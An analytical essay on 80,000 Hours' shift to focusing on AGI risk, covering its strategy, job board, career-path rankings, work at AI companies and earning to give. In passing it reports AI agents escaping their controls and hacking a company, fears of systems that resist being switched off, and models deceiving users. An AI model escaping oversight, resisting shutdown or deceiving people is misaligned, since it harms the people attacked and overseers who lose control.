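AI risk had been first on 80,000 Hours' list for nine years before the staff organised most of their work around it. On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary.

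### Why it narrowed its focus

The staff thought it plausible, though far from guaranteed, that AI companies would build AGI by 2030. Five years earlier, most of them would have predicted a much later date. 80,000 Hours also argued that governments and companies hadn't yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so people who got involved soon could help shape them. Its first priority was to cover AI safety well, but it had too few writers and researchers to do so.

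The announcement mattered more to other causes than the ranking had because 80,000 Hours was short of staff. It could rank AI first and still write about nuclear weapons, but a writer who spends a month on nuclear weapons can't spend it on AI.

80,000 Hours set four goals for 2025: develop deeper views on the biggest risks and how to reduce them, explain to people why and how they could help, connect users with jobs in the field, and build a faster internal culture in which staff automated what they could.

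80,000 Hours has since changed the date in its announcement, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. The page now says AGI could plausibly arrive "within the next decade". According to a footnote, it referred to 2030 through January 2026. The staff still think AGI by 2030 is plausible, but they now consider it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035, and they put less than 50% on either period.

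80,000 Hours moved its expected date for AGI later but kept its strategy. That is defensible, because if AGI were coming in 2033, a newcomer could still join a small field and help shape the laws on AI. But the later date weakens the case for hurrying and for preferring work that produces results within a year or two.

### What stayed the same

The ranking didn't change that March. Many staff already considered AI the most important problem, and advisers already gave priority to people interested in it. 80,000 Hours said its values hadn't changed either, and it still aimed to do the most good without favouring any cause for its own sake.

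It also said it still didn't think everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI. It suggested that readers check whether their plans matched their estimates of when AGI will arrive, and consider their own situation and fit.

The old articles stayed online, though the staff warned that they might do less to promote those on topics other than AI. In September 2026, the menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still linked to profiles of factory farming, global health and climate change. AI careers had a separate entry at the top, next to the career guide.

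Some forum readers would have preferred a new organisation for AI, with 80,000 Hours continuing to cover many causes. A staff member replied that they had considered a separate AI website and might still create one. But 80,000 Hours had to decide what to do with its existing staff and website, and the website didn't convey how urgent they thought AI was.

### How the programmes changed

The staff choose what to work on by asking how much it would help AI go better, rather than how closely it relates to AI. Work on engineered pandemics can qualify, for instance, because AI may make them easier to cause.

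The effect on each programme depended on how much time covering other causes took away from AI. Adding a global health vacancy to the job board takes little time away from finding AI vacancies, so the board kept listing such jobs but raised its standard for them. Writing a new article on global health takes more time, so 80,000 Hours told readers to assume that it wouldn't publish new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future.

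In September 2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) published a review of its work from 2023 to mid-2025. By then the web team had added an AI section to the site, revised the list of problems, and written profiles of AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse and gradual disempowerment (the worry that people will slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of what they do). The staff felt that the change had gone well and that the office had more energy and excitement, but they admit that the review's brevity made it more positive than it would otherwise have been.

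The podcast had further to go than the advising service. Only about 12 of 38 episodes on its main feed in 2024 were about AI, and the team expected to raise the share to about 80% over the next two years. The work of one host, Luisa Rodriguez, shows the difference. In 80,000 Hours' *Author archive*, her interviews from 2024 cover fish, insects, vaccines and why babies are born small in Uttar Pradesh. All six of the episodes listed from September to November 2026 are about AI. They include 80,000 Hours' *Inside the first AI-coordinated cyberattack on a real company*, in which she explains how hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and hacked another firm. (Rob Wiblin, another of the podcast's hosts, did find time in 2026 for a video on how intergalactic wars would end.)

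80,000 Hours decided in mid-2024, before the announcement, to start a video programme. Its YouTube channel, AI in Context, opened in July 2025 with a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, leads to human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. The video team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, according to its retrospective on the EA Forum, but the film had 5.1 million by the time of that review. The team's first two long films cost $0.11 and $0.39 per hour of viewing, including staff time.

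People had already spent more than twice as many hours on 80,000 Hours' content in 2025 as in the whole of 2024, largely because of video. This is weak evidence of any effect on careers, because watching a film for half an hour is a much smaller commitment than planning a job change. 80,000 Hours also thinks that the podcast's YouTube audience may be less engaged than its audience elsewhere.

The advisers raised their standard for accepting applicants, which cut the number of calls by about 20%. They also began offering calls to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. The headhunting service, which serves employers in AI safety and governance, used a language model to cut the staff time per search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. The team then completed 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, up from a previous record of 47.

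By the end of the year the headhunters had partly changed their minds about automation. In 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, they said that a few excellent searches for top organisations seemed more valuable than many good ones, so they were concentrating on searches that people carry out with AI's help. Their database was also a serious limit. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours advertised for someone to improve it in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, and said that about half the people employers eventually hired for the roles it was trying to fill had never been in the database.

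Some changes in 2025 had little to do with AGI. 80,000 Hours planned to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million because an internal analysis found that paid advertising wasn't attracting promising users cheaply enough.

### Fewer jobs in other causes

By mid-2025, the job board's staff were relying more on outside evaluators to find good employers in global health, animal welfare and climate change, and accepted that they might miss less established ones. A year later, 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in those three areas. It would still post junior jobs, and would link to other boards that specialise in these causes.

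Several AI models released since late 2025 had improved faster than the post's author expected. 80,000 Hours now thought it quite plausible that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly, would arrive within five years. The author thought this was relatively unlikely to go well by default, and called the situation "all-hands-on-deck".

The author argues that work on AI has become much more valuable than work in the other three areas, so the job board should direct people toward AI. The 2025 argument was about how the organisation's own staff spent their time, but listing a senior job in malaria control probably still takes little effort. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours had also said that older people can often contribute sooner than younger ones, which may be why the cut applied to senior jobs.

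### A broad book and a narrow newsletter

The new edition of the career guide, which Penguin Random House published on 26 May 2026, kept much of its earlier breadth. 80,000 Hours decided in March 2025 to go ahead with it because the text was nearly ready, it had a book deal, and a published book would reach more people. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* introduced it as "fully re-written for the modern AI moment". 80,000 Hours described it more modestly, as still a guide to finding a fulfilling, high-impact career, with updated ideas and two new chapters on AI. Its ranking still covers causes such as global health and climate change.

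The newsletter is much narrower. All 12 pieces that 80,000 Hours published there between 24 September and 30 November 2026 are about AI, and several are more about politics than careers. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin recommended measures he thought could pass despite a presidential veto, such as making companies protect their models from theft. Ten days earlier, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he had called for more employees, journalists and campaigners to hold the companies to account. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), published on 24 November, covers lectures in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that development should probably slow down now.

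80,000 Hours may want to do more of this. That autumn it advertised for its first senior in-house lawyer, saying that some of its most ambitious plans depended on legal questions such as how much policy work a UK charity can do.

In the same advertisement, 80,000 Hours said it had nearly doubled in size since mid-2025. A lack of staff had been one reason to drop other topics, but it hasn't brought them back as it has grown. That makes sense if 80,000 Hours thinks one more article on AI is still worth more than a first new article on something else. The strategy now depends less on limited capacity and more on AI really being a much more important problem than the others.

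### The appeal of 30 November 2026

In the latest of the 12 pieces, Rodriguez asked people who think superintelligence might be only a year or two away to spend 2027 working on AI safety. She asked those who thought they could do such work to make a plan that week and aim to apply for several jobs before Christmas. She also asked people working on other important problems to stop. She said this was "extremely painful" to ask, and that they could go back to their work if humanity got through the next few years.

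When people asked her whether they should switch, she used to answer "Yeah, maybe", because many of them were already saving children's lives or protecting animals from cruelty. She now sees little uncertainty about which problem matters most. She thinks the leading companies are close to handing AI development over to their own models, and that within 12 to 18 months they could have systems that are smarter than people in every way, don't do what people want, and can't be switched off. If so, each month of delay would use up a good part of the time left.

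Rodriguez's advice on what to do relied on Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's funding of projects meant to help if there is little time. Zabel thinks most people should try to influence AI companies (from inside or outside), work on policy that can move very fast, or do safety research that produces useful results quickly. Rodriguez disclosed that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders and also funds some of the groups she recommended.

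She acknowledged that applicants may hear nothing back, and said her colleagues in the advising service had told her that many people drop out once they see how much work a switch takes. She recommended online courses, writing and side projects as ways for people to learn the field and show employers what they can do.

Her claim that organisations can't find the right people fits the earlier evidence that employers are short of people with particular experience. An operations director at a malaria charity might well be someone they need, while a recent graduate at the same charity would probably be one of many applicants. Either could apply at little risk, and Rodriguez suggested starting with just one application or conversation. Resigning from a job that does a lot of good before getting an offer would be much riskier.

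### Rodriguez's view and the organisation's

The appeal seems to be Rodriguez's own, since she wrote it in the first person and called it "my ask of you". But 80,000 Hours published it on its podcast and in its newsletter, and she recommended the organisation's AI adviser, a chatbot that suggests jobs, as a first step.

80,000 Hours' official statements are closer to hers on the ranking than on what individuals should do. In its May 2026 strategy, it calls the largest risks from AI the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". In its newsletter's description, it more cautiously calls them "likely the most pressing issue". It doesn't ask people to leave other causes in either statement.

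Her colleagues have also given softer advice. Five days before the appeal, Wiblin wrote in 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that it would be fantastic if readers could switch to full-time work on AI, but most people can't. He suggested other ways to help, starting with telling friends, family and colleagues about their concerns. When Todd's book came out in May, he described scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*, he argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, because a new graduate and a senior official are in very different positions.

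The organisation's published forecasts vary as well. An article on its website that autumn put the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%, though its author thought the heads of the AI companies expected it too soon. On the organisation's podcast in 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord said transformative AI was likely a decade away, while Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, expected superintelligence in two to three years.

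Rodriguez didn't strictly contradict the 2025 statement that not everyone should work on AI, since she asked only people who could do the work. But in 2025, 80,000 Hours told people already doing valuable work elsewhere to consider their timelines, situation and fit, while Rodriguez told them to stop what they were doing. Someone who accepts the ranking but expects AGI around 2035 isn't in the group Rodriguez was addressing, and has less reason to leave in a hurry.

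Nobody seems to have published a response by 4 December, four days later. It is too early to know whether people in other causes have acted on the request.

### What would make 80,000 Hours change course

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours called the strategy a bet that might not pay off, and said it would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing the overall approach. It planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, so that it could react quickly. Its examples were new information about the likely course of AI or about how much the organisation could achieve under the new strategy. The staff member who answered critics on the forum added that they would look for unexpected downsides and check whether events matched their expectations.

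These examples describe kinds of evidence without specifying what result would count. The September 2025 review, which the staff deliberately limited to looking back, doesn't include a more specific list, and neither does the update for the second half of 2025 or the May 2026 strategy. According to 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews*, short updates every six months have replaced the old in-depth reviews, at least one of which included plans for the coming year.

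The strategy says 80,000 Hours would work on something else if it stopped ranking AI first, and sets no other condition. But the narrow focus could be a mistake even if AI stays first, because broader coverage might bring more people into AI work. The staff member on the forum accepted that 80,000 Hours might reach less of its traditional audience, and that this could reduce its impact on AI. To find out, the organisation could track people who later moved into AI work, and compare how many first came for general career advice or another cause with how many first came for the AI content.

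80,000 Hours could also say in advance how far its forecasts would have to move to affect its strategy. When the staff replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade" in early 2026, outsiders couldn't judge whether the revision was large enough to matter, because 80,000 Hours had never said what date would affect the strategy.

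## Which kinds of AI risk work are ranked highest?

80,000 Hours no longer publishes a full ranking of jobs in AI risk. In June 2026, it listed 24 top career paths and labelled six a "key bottleneck": AI safety fieldbuilding, grantmaking, pandemic prevention, US electoral politics, scaling organisations and technical governance. Technical safety research, AI security and most government jobs had no label. The order within each group was not a ranking, since paths were listed alphabetically, apart from those whose guides were still to come.

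### From ranks to bottlenecks

Nine months earlier, 80,000 Hours still ranked 11 paths by expected impact, given its view of the most pressing problems and assuming that a person would fit each path equally well. A further group of paths had no order. The main kinds of AI work moved as follows:

| Kind of work | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance and policy | 1st | Several paths; technical governance is a key bottleneck |
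| Technical safety research | 2nd | No label |
| Information security | 4th | No label |
| Grantmaking | 7th | Key bottleneck |
| Getting other people into the work | 8th | Key bottleneck (AI safety fieldbuilding) |
| Operations | 10th | Key bottleneck (scaling organisations) |
| Founding organisations | Not ranked | No label |
| Public communication | Not ranked | No label |
| Jobs at AI companies | Not ranked | Not on the list |

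80,000 Hours doesn't define the new label, but a bottleneck is normally a shortage that holds up everything else. Ranking work by bottlenecks is different from ranking it by expected impact for someone equally suited to each option, so the table doesn't show that 80,000 Hours now values technical research less. The table fits the earlier evidence that employers are short of experienced people.

80,000 Hours has a stake in one of these labels, because *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists the organisation's own career advice as an example of the work. As with its 2014 list, 80,000 Hours may have chosen the work because it believed in it, but outsiders have more reason to check this label than the others.

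### Research and security

Technical safety researchers look for ways to stop AI systems behaving dangerously. Some try to align systems with what people want. Others study what goes on inside a model, and some, including staff at METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, test how much harm a model could do. If they find a dangerous tendency early enough, developers can fix it before releasing the model. The work suits people who are strong in machine learning and programming, and many enter the field through a doctorate or a fellowship such as MATS.

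Findings from alignment research reduce risk only if companies use them, and companies may also use them to build more powerful products. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more answers like those rated highly. This made models easier to control but also more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, though experts disagree about which research does.

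AI security specialists protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model without the developer's safeguards. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. Experienced security engineers from other industries need less retraining for this work than most newcomers. However, protecting a dangerous model from theft does not stop the company that owns it from being careless with it.

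### Policy and advocacy

A government can require every company to take safety measures. The policy jobs on 80,000 Hours' list include posts in federal agencies and Congress, research into which policies would work, and technical governance, which requires knowledge of both the technology and policy. A specialist in technical governance might design the test that a law requires a model to pass, and work out how an inspector could tell if a company had cheated.

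In a 2026 newsletter article on switching careers, 80,000 Hours says people with government experience have especially good opportunities, even if that experience has nothing to do with AI. Newcomers can try the work through internships, fellowships or temporary placements. *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, a guide on the EA Forum, says moving between different kinds of governance work over a career may help.

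Policy work can easily achieve nothing. After the elections of November 2026, Wiblin counted 56 Democrats in the new Senate. A bill needs 60 votes there to overcome a filibuster, and 67 votes plus 290 in the House to override a presidential veto. A congressional aide could therefore spend two years on an excellent bill that never becomes law. However, Wiblin sees signs of support in both parties for some measures, such as protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Electoral politics may be on the list of bottlenecks because a few more seats can decide which bills pass.

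Advocates try to get decision-makers and the public to act. Groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project push for strong state laws, while Nightingale and the Midas Project publicise what AI companies are doing. 80,000 Hours says demand is growing for people from journalism, marketing and social media, because insiders have written most of the material on AI safety for one another. But advocacy may backfire. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the think tank Rethink Priorities, believes much of it already has, because telling people how important AI would be encouraged some of them to build it. He advises advocates to stress that AI is dangerous.

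### Running, staffing and funding organisations

Organisations also need people to manage staff, hire, handle money and plan growth. 80,000 Hours used to call this work operations. It now has a broader review, *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, aimed especially at people who have held senior positions in growing nonprofits or start-ups. Experts told 80,000 Hours that a lack of such people was a significant bottleneck.

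These candidates have trouble entering the field. Employers want managers who know it and have good strategic judgement, but good candidates are often in mid-career, with little time for courses and networking. The EA Forum version of *Scaling organisations making AI go well career review* adds that a researcher can show an employer her papers, whereas a manager has no such proof of her judgement. A manager's impact is also limited by her organisation's, so doubling the organisation's size achieves nothing if its research is useless.

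Fieldbuilders bring people into AI safety and help them become useful. They may write and teach a course, match newcomers with mentors, organise events or manage researchers. In its EA Forum post *Building the field of AI safety*, 80,000 Hours claims that many people have left promising research or policy careers for fieldbuilding and done even more good.

The usual argument for fieldbuilding is that someone who persuades two equally talented people to work on a problem does twice as much good as she would by working on it herself, but this holds only if neither would have come anyway and both find useful work. Suppose she recruits two people a year, half of whom would have come without her, and 60% of recruits find jobs. She then adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 of a worker a year, or 1.2 workers after two years. Fieldbuilding can therefore still do more good than direct work if the recruits stay,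 but its advantage is much smaller than it first appears.

Grantmakers decide which projects get money, so they need to know the field well enough to find good proposals and reject bad ones. Rodriguez says there is "serious money waiting for good projects", which suggests that the field is short of good projects and people to assess them. The shortage of projects is also a reason to found an organisation. A founder can begin with a small side project to see if anyone wants it. Rodriguez's colleague Luca built a platform to match people with AI safety jobs, and 80,000 Hours hired him after someone who had seen it recommended him. But a new organisation may fail, or compete with existing ones for the same few managers.

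### Research or political will?

Rodriguez took three priorities from Claire Zabel: influencing AI companies, fast-moving policy and quick safety research. These are for a world with little time left, so speed matters more in Zabel's ranking than in 80,000 Hours' list. This helps explain why fieldbuilding isn't among her three priorities, since a recruit may need months or years to become useful. Zabel also includes work inside AI companies, which isn't a separate path on the 80,000 Hours list.

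Dickens ranks advocacy above both technical and policy research, mainly because it is more neglected. Rethink Priorities' summary of his report estimates that work on getting safety measures adopted receives less than a tenth as much money as research. He also cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. If returns are logarithmic and the two kinds of work are otherwise equally useful, these rough estimates imply that an extra dollar does more than ten times as much good in advocacy as in research, and that an extra advocate does as much good as three extra governance researchers.

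Dickens is also more hopeful about policy than about solving alignment. He thinks researchers are nowhere near a solution, whereas California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, which failed only because the governor vetoed it. He acknowledges he has no background in policy and spent only three months on the report. He responds to the worry that advocacy backfires by citing his earlier review, which found that peaceful protests increased public support, but he admits he has no direct evidence about milder forms of advocacy.

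In 2026 some people made the stronger claim that the bottleneck is political will, not research. They argue that AI companies already know of many cheap safety measures and don't use them, so inventing another achieves little until someone makes the companies act. Competition makes them unlikely to act unprompted. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that a company that holds back may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests on its new model, Astra. Outside testers told the company they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and by her account OpenAI released it anyway.

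Defenders of research reply that a law can't require companies to use a method that nobody has invented. Existing measures may work on today's systems but fail on a superintelligence. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* adds that researchers who run out of time can leave an unfinished research programme for AI systems to continue. Without that programme, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This is a fair reason to keep some slow research going, but only if people can trust the AI to do the research. Research can also create political will, because a demonstration of a model deceiving its users may persuade a minister who would ignore a warning.

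Both sides can be right in different circumstances, because research and political will multiply each other. Suppose that the best known safety measures would remove 50% of the risk if companies fully applied them, but companies apply only 20% of them. The reduction in risk is then

$$0.5 \times 0.2 = 10\%$$

If safety measures would remove 50% of the risk when fully applied, and companies apply 20% of them, the risk falls by 10%. Raising adoption by ten percentage points increases that reduction to 15%, while making the measures ten points more effective increases it to only 12%. If the measures would remove just 10% of the risk and companies already applied 60% of them, the reduction would start at 6%. The same gain in adoption would raise it to 7%, and the same gain in effectiveness would raise it to 12%, so research would help far more. The case for political will therefore seems strongest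 for today's systems, where useful measures exist and companies neglect them. It is weaker for superintelligence, where the known measures may not work. The comparison also depends on how much effort each ten-point gain takes, and nobody has good figures for that.

### Jobs at AI companies

The most controversial jobs are those at OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals. 80,000 Hours gave the verdict "it's complicated" in its review of them, which it last substantially updated in August 2024.

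The review supports jobs in technical safety research, some governance work, writing and applying the company's safety policies, and protecting its models from theft. Staff in these jobs have access to stronger models, more computing power and better information than outsiders do. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI advertised for a researcher to protect models against data poisoning (tampering with what they learn from) and interpret their reasoning. The job also included tracking how far the models were automating OpenAI's own research, which few outsiders could do. The pay was $295,000 to $445,000, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*.

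80,000 Hours also thinks a responsible AI company could do a lot of good by setting an example, warning others about dangers it finds in its own systems and lobbying for sensible laws. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied its precautions to how capable its models were, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar policies within about a year. But a company needs to stay near the front of the field to have this influence, which means building ever more powerful AI.

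The main objection to working at AI companies is that the work speeds up the development of dangerous systems. 80,000 Hours says this is true of the "overwhelming majority" of jobs there, including jobs in sales, design and marketing. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work whose main effect is to speed up progress toward transformative AI, though it allows exceptions. One argument for such work is that a slowdown now might lead to a faster and more dangerous rush later, when computing power is more plentiful. Another is that a careful company that stays ahead might keep reckless ones from taking the lead. Anyone who relies on the second argument needs good reason to think that their employer is the careful one.

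The 2024 review treated work on training larger models as the most harmful, and fine-tuning and building applications as less harmful. That distinction has probably weakened, because companies now get more of their progress from training after the initial run.

80,000 Hours doesn't accept, in this case, the argument that taking a harmful job makes little difference because someone else would do it anyway. High pay and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent, so an extra applicant probably means more of the work gets done.

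Colleagues may also lead an employee to worry less about the risks through social influence rather than good arguments. High pay that rises the longer she stays may make it hard to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or mention the agreements themselves.

80,000 Hours had become more cautious by 2024. The first version of its article on these jobs, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, listed among the advantages that "many roles" could do a lot to reduce risk and that staff might shape the company's approach to governance. The 2024 version changed "many" to "some" and dropped the point about governance. It says that influencing a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join, though it can be a bonus. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explains that events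 over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about these jobs, but it still thought some people should take them.

That July, Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, argued on the EA Forum that 80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI jobs from its job board, because the company's conduct, including the secret agreements, had shown that it couldn't be trusted. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI, but that listing a job didn't mean endorsing the employer. The board had already cut its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work. They disagreed mainly about whether a safety researcher can do good at a company she doesn't trust. Barnes's answer is reasonable for jobs with a clear safety purpose, provided the company doesn't move the researcher to other work after she joins.

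By 2026, 80,000 Hours was putting more weight on what employees could do by speaking up. Its *What should you do next?* tells staff at leading companies that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". Zabel thinks how they use their voice may matter more than anything else they do there. In October 2026, 80,000 Hours published advice from Wiblin telling these employees to move immediately if their current project wasn't their best chance to delay AI that improves itself, or to make it safer.

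Wiblin argues that employees have power because companies fear that staff who come to see them as the bad guys will leave, and that others won't join. But people can lose their jobs for objecting. OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn and, according to Wiblin, gave each a different reason. It later mentioned a larger breach of trust without saying exactly what it was. Wiblin cites a Wall Street Journal report suggesting that the firings resulted from an investigation into leaks, so it isn't clear that the company was punishing dissent.

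80,000 Hours offers three examples of influence by people at OpenAI. In the first, current employees raised concerns about OpenAI's political activities, and the company responded with clarifications and commitments. The other two examples are people who left. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*. These two examples show that a job at an AI company can be good preparation for work elsewhere, but they are weak evidence that employees can influence a company from inside.

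This newer advice is also mostly for people who already work at the companies. A company may listen this year to a senior researcher it can't easily replace. A new recruit would need time to earn that attention, and may not have enough time if staff are about to lose their influence. For someone deciding whether to join, the 2024 advice to judge the job mainly by the work itself still seems right.

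### Two candidates and four paths

People who agree about the value of each path may still rank their own options in opposite orders. Suppose there are two candidates, Maya and Tom. Maya is finishing a doctorate in machine learning. Tom has spent 15 years in a state health department and now manages 40 people. As before, a path's score is its potential, which is the same for both candidates, times the person's fit. All the numbers are guesses for illustration.

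| Path | Potential | Maya's fit | Maya's score | Tom's fit | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | 3 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Advocacy | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Government policy | 4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Scaling organisations | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 6.5 |

Maya's best option is research, even though it has the lowest potential of the four, and her worst is scaling organisations, which has the highest. Tom's order is the reverse.

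Tom's first choice depends on how quickly he can learn the field. If employers are right that managers need to understand AI safety, his fit may be below 1.3 at first. If it is below 0.96, government policy would rank first, and he could start there with the experience he already has.

The argument about political will matters more to Maya because she should switch to advocacy if she rates its potential above about 4.9, while Tom should switch only if he rates it above 7.2. Taking the funding estimate in Dickens's report at face value would put advocacy's potential at 30 or more, high enough for both to switch, but a single rough estimate of neglectedness shouldn't count for that much. Each of them could test their fit for advocacy before giving up a better-known strength.

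Now suppose an AI company offers Maya a safety research job. Its models and computing power would make her 50% more productive, which raises her score from 3.9 to 5.85. The offer beats outside research only if her work there does less than about 2 points of harm by speeding up dangerous development. She should also ask how much of her time would go to safety, because if the company moved her onto product work for more than a third of it, she would do less safety research than she could outside, before counting any harm from the products.

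## Is it better to earn and donate or to work on AI risk directly?

Someone who can't get a job on AI risk, or who would do it only slightly better than the next candidate, can still pay others to do the work. Earning to give means taking a better-paid job than one otherwise would and donating much of the extra income. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* puts the typical donation at 20% to 50% of salary and says the job itself has to be harmless or useful.

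### The original case

Part of MacAskill's early argument was that one well-paid graduate could fund two charity workers. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google who earned $250,000 and donated half of it. The head of a typical American nonprofit then earned about $65,000, so Kaufman's donations could have paid nearly two such salaries, and he still had $125,000 to live on. As 80,000 Hours points out, this doesn't prove that he did more good at Google, because there may have been no good nonprofit leader in need of funding.

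Kaufman and his wife gave away about $2 million in 13 years. About half went to charities that GiveWell recommends, and he thinks that money saved around 200 lives at $5,000 each. In 2022 he left Google to work on a system for detecting new pandemics in wastewater, and the couple now expect to do most of their good through their jobs.

Donations are also flexible. A programmer can fund biologists this year and lobbyists the next without retraining, which helps someone who is very unsure which problem matters most.

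Earning to give got far more attention than the rest of the advice. 80,000 Hours still lists an Economist article headed "To help save the world, become a banker not a doctor" among its press highlights. In 2015, MacAskill wrote on the 80,000 Hours website that the organisation had led with earning to give as a marketing strategy and hadn't discouraged journalists from focusing on it. He regretted this, because he hadn't realised how firmly the idea would stay in people's minds.

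MacAskill also asked the team what share of altruistic graduates from a good university who were open to any career should aim to earn to give in the long term. Four people answered, giving 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%. MacAskill called it a straw poll, and it shows only what the staff believed. His reasons for a low share were that organisations reported being shorter of people than of money, that some donors could already pay several salaries each, and that Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, planned to spend billions. He also argued that many altruistic people want a well-paid job anyway, so those willing to do anything should probably do something other than earn to give. He made an exception for people who think cash transfers to the very poor are among the best ways to help, since such programmes can absorb a lot of money.

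About a month later, in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, Hurford suggested that 50%, or even 80%, of the whole movement should earn and donate. MacAskill had asked only about the next graduate with no fixed preferences. Half of the movement could reasonably be donors even if that graduate should do direct work.

In October 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed earning to give among its "other top paths", separately from its paths in AI.

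### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

The most famous person to earn to give was Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to make money to donate. 80,000 Hours featured him on its website. In 2022 FTX went bankrupt and billions of dollars of customers' money went missing. He was sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that effective altruism had grown steadily until the collapse, which badly damaged it. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism says it is now recovering.

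The case is strong evidence of the risks of trying to get extremely rich. 80,000 Hours thinks a few people who become that rich might give more than everyone else who earns to give combined. That makes the strategy attractive, but such wealth also gives them a lot of power and a fortune to protect. 80,000 Hours is now unsure how much to recommend the strategy. It suggests that anyone who tries it should have formal checks on their conduct and advisers willing to confront them, and should plan in advance how to give the money away.

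It also shows the limits of a rule against harmful jobs, because running an exchange may look harmless to outsiders while the founder is misusing deposits. 80,000 Hours now says doing harm for the greater good is almost never a good idea. That is stricter than the view in MacAskill's early paper that large enough donations could sometimes justify a harmful job.

The people FTX funded suffered too. Its foundation had briefly become a large funder of AI safety, and some people left paid jobs to start projects in the field. When the money disappeared, they had to compete for the remaining funding.

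None of this is much evidence about an accountant who gives away a fifth of her salary, since she has no customers' deposits to take and no large business to protect. The fraud also doesn't show that donations achieve less than direct work. Power can also corrupt a minister or the head of a large charity, and 80,000 Hours doesn't advise people to avoid those jobs.

### Comparing a donation with a hire

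80,000 Hours suggests asking hiring managers how large an annual donation their organisation would give up to have an applicant instead of the next candidate. The answer can also help the applicant choose between donating and direct work.

Suppose an organisation would give up $400,000 a year to employ someone who could instead donate $150,000 a year. Her work is then worth about 2.7 times as much to the organisation as her donations. She would have to donate $400,000 a year to match the value of her work, which few people can do because it would take half of an $800,000 salary.

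The $400,000 depends heavily on the next candidate, though. In this example, the organisation values her work at $800,000 a year and the next candidate's at half as much, and would pay them the same salary. The break-even donation falls quickly if the next candidate is better than that:

| Next candidate's work as a share of hers | Break-even donation per year |
|---|---|
| 50% | $400,000 |
| 75% | $200,000 |
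| 81% | About $150,000 |
| 90% | $80,000 |
| 95% | $40,000 |

She should therefore donate if the next candidate is more than about 81% as good as she is. The earlier estimate for a complex job with 100 applicants was 95%, which would make her donation worth nearly four times as much as her work.

That changes again if the post might stay empty. With a salary of $100,000, an empty post would cost the organisation $800,000 − $100,000 = $700,000 a year. If the next candidate is 95% as good but there is a 30% chance that the employer would hire nobody, her work is worth

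$$0.7 \times 40{,}000 + 0.3 \times 700{,}000 = \$238{,}000$$

Direct work is then ahead of her $150,000 donation. The two are equal when the chance of an empty post is one in six. So an experienced manager whom nobody could replace should usually take the job, and a graduate who narrowly beat a strong field may do more good as a donor. (This leaves out what the next candidate would do if he didn't get the job, which favours direct work if he would do something useful elsewhere.)

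She could also donate to a different organisation from the one that wants to hire her. If it would achieve three times as much with each dollar, her $150,000 would do as much good as $450,000 given to the first organisation, which is more than the original $400,000.

### What employers say they would give up

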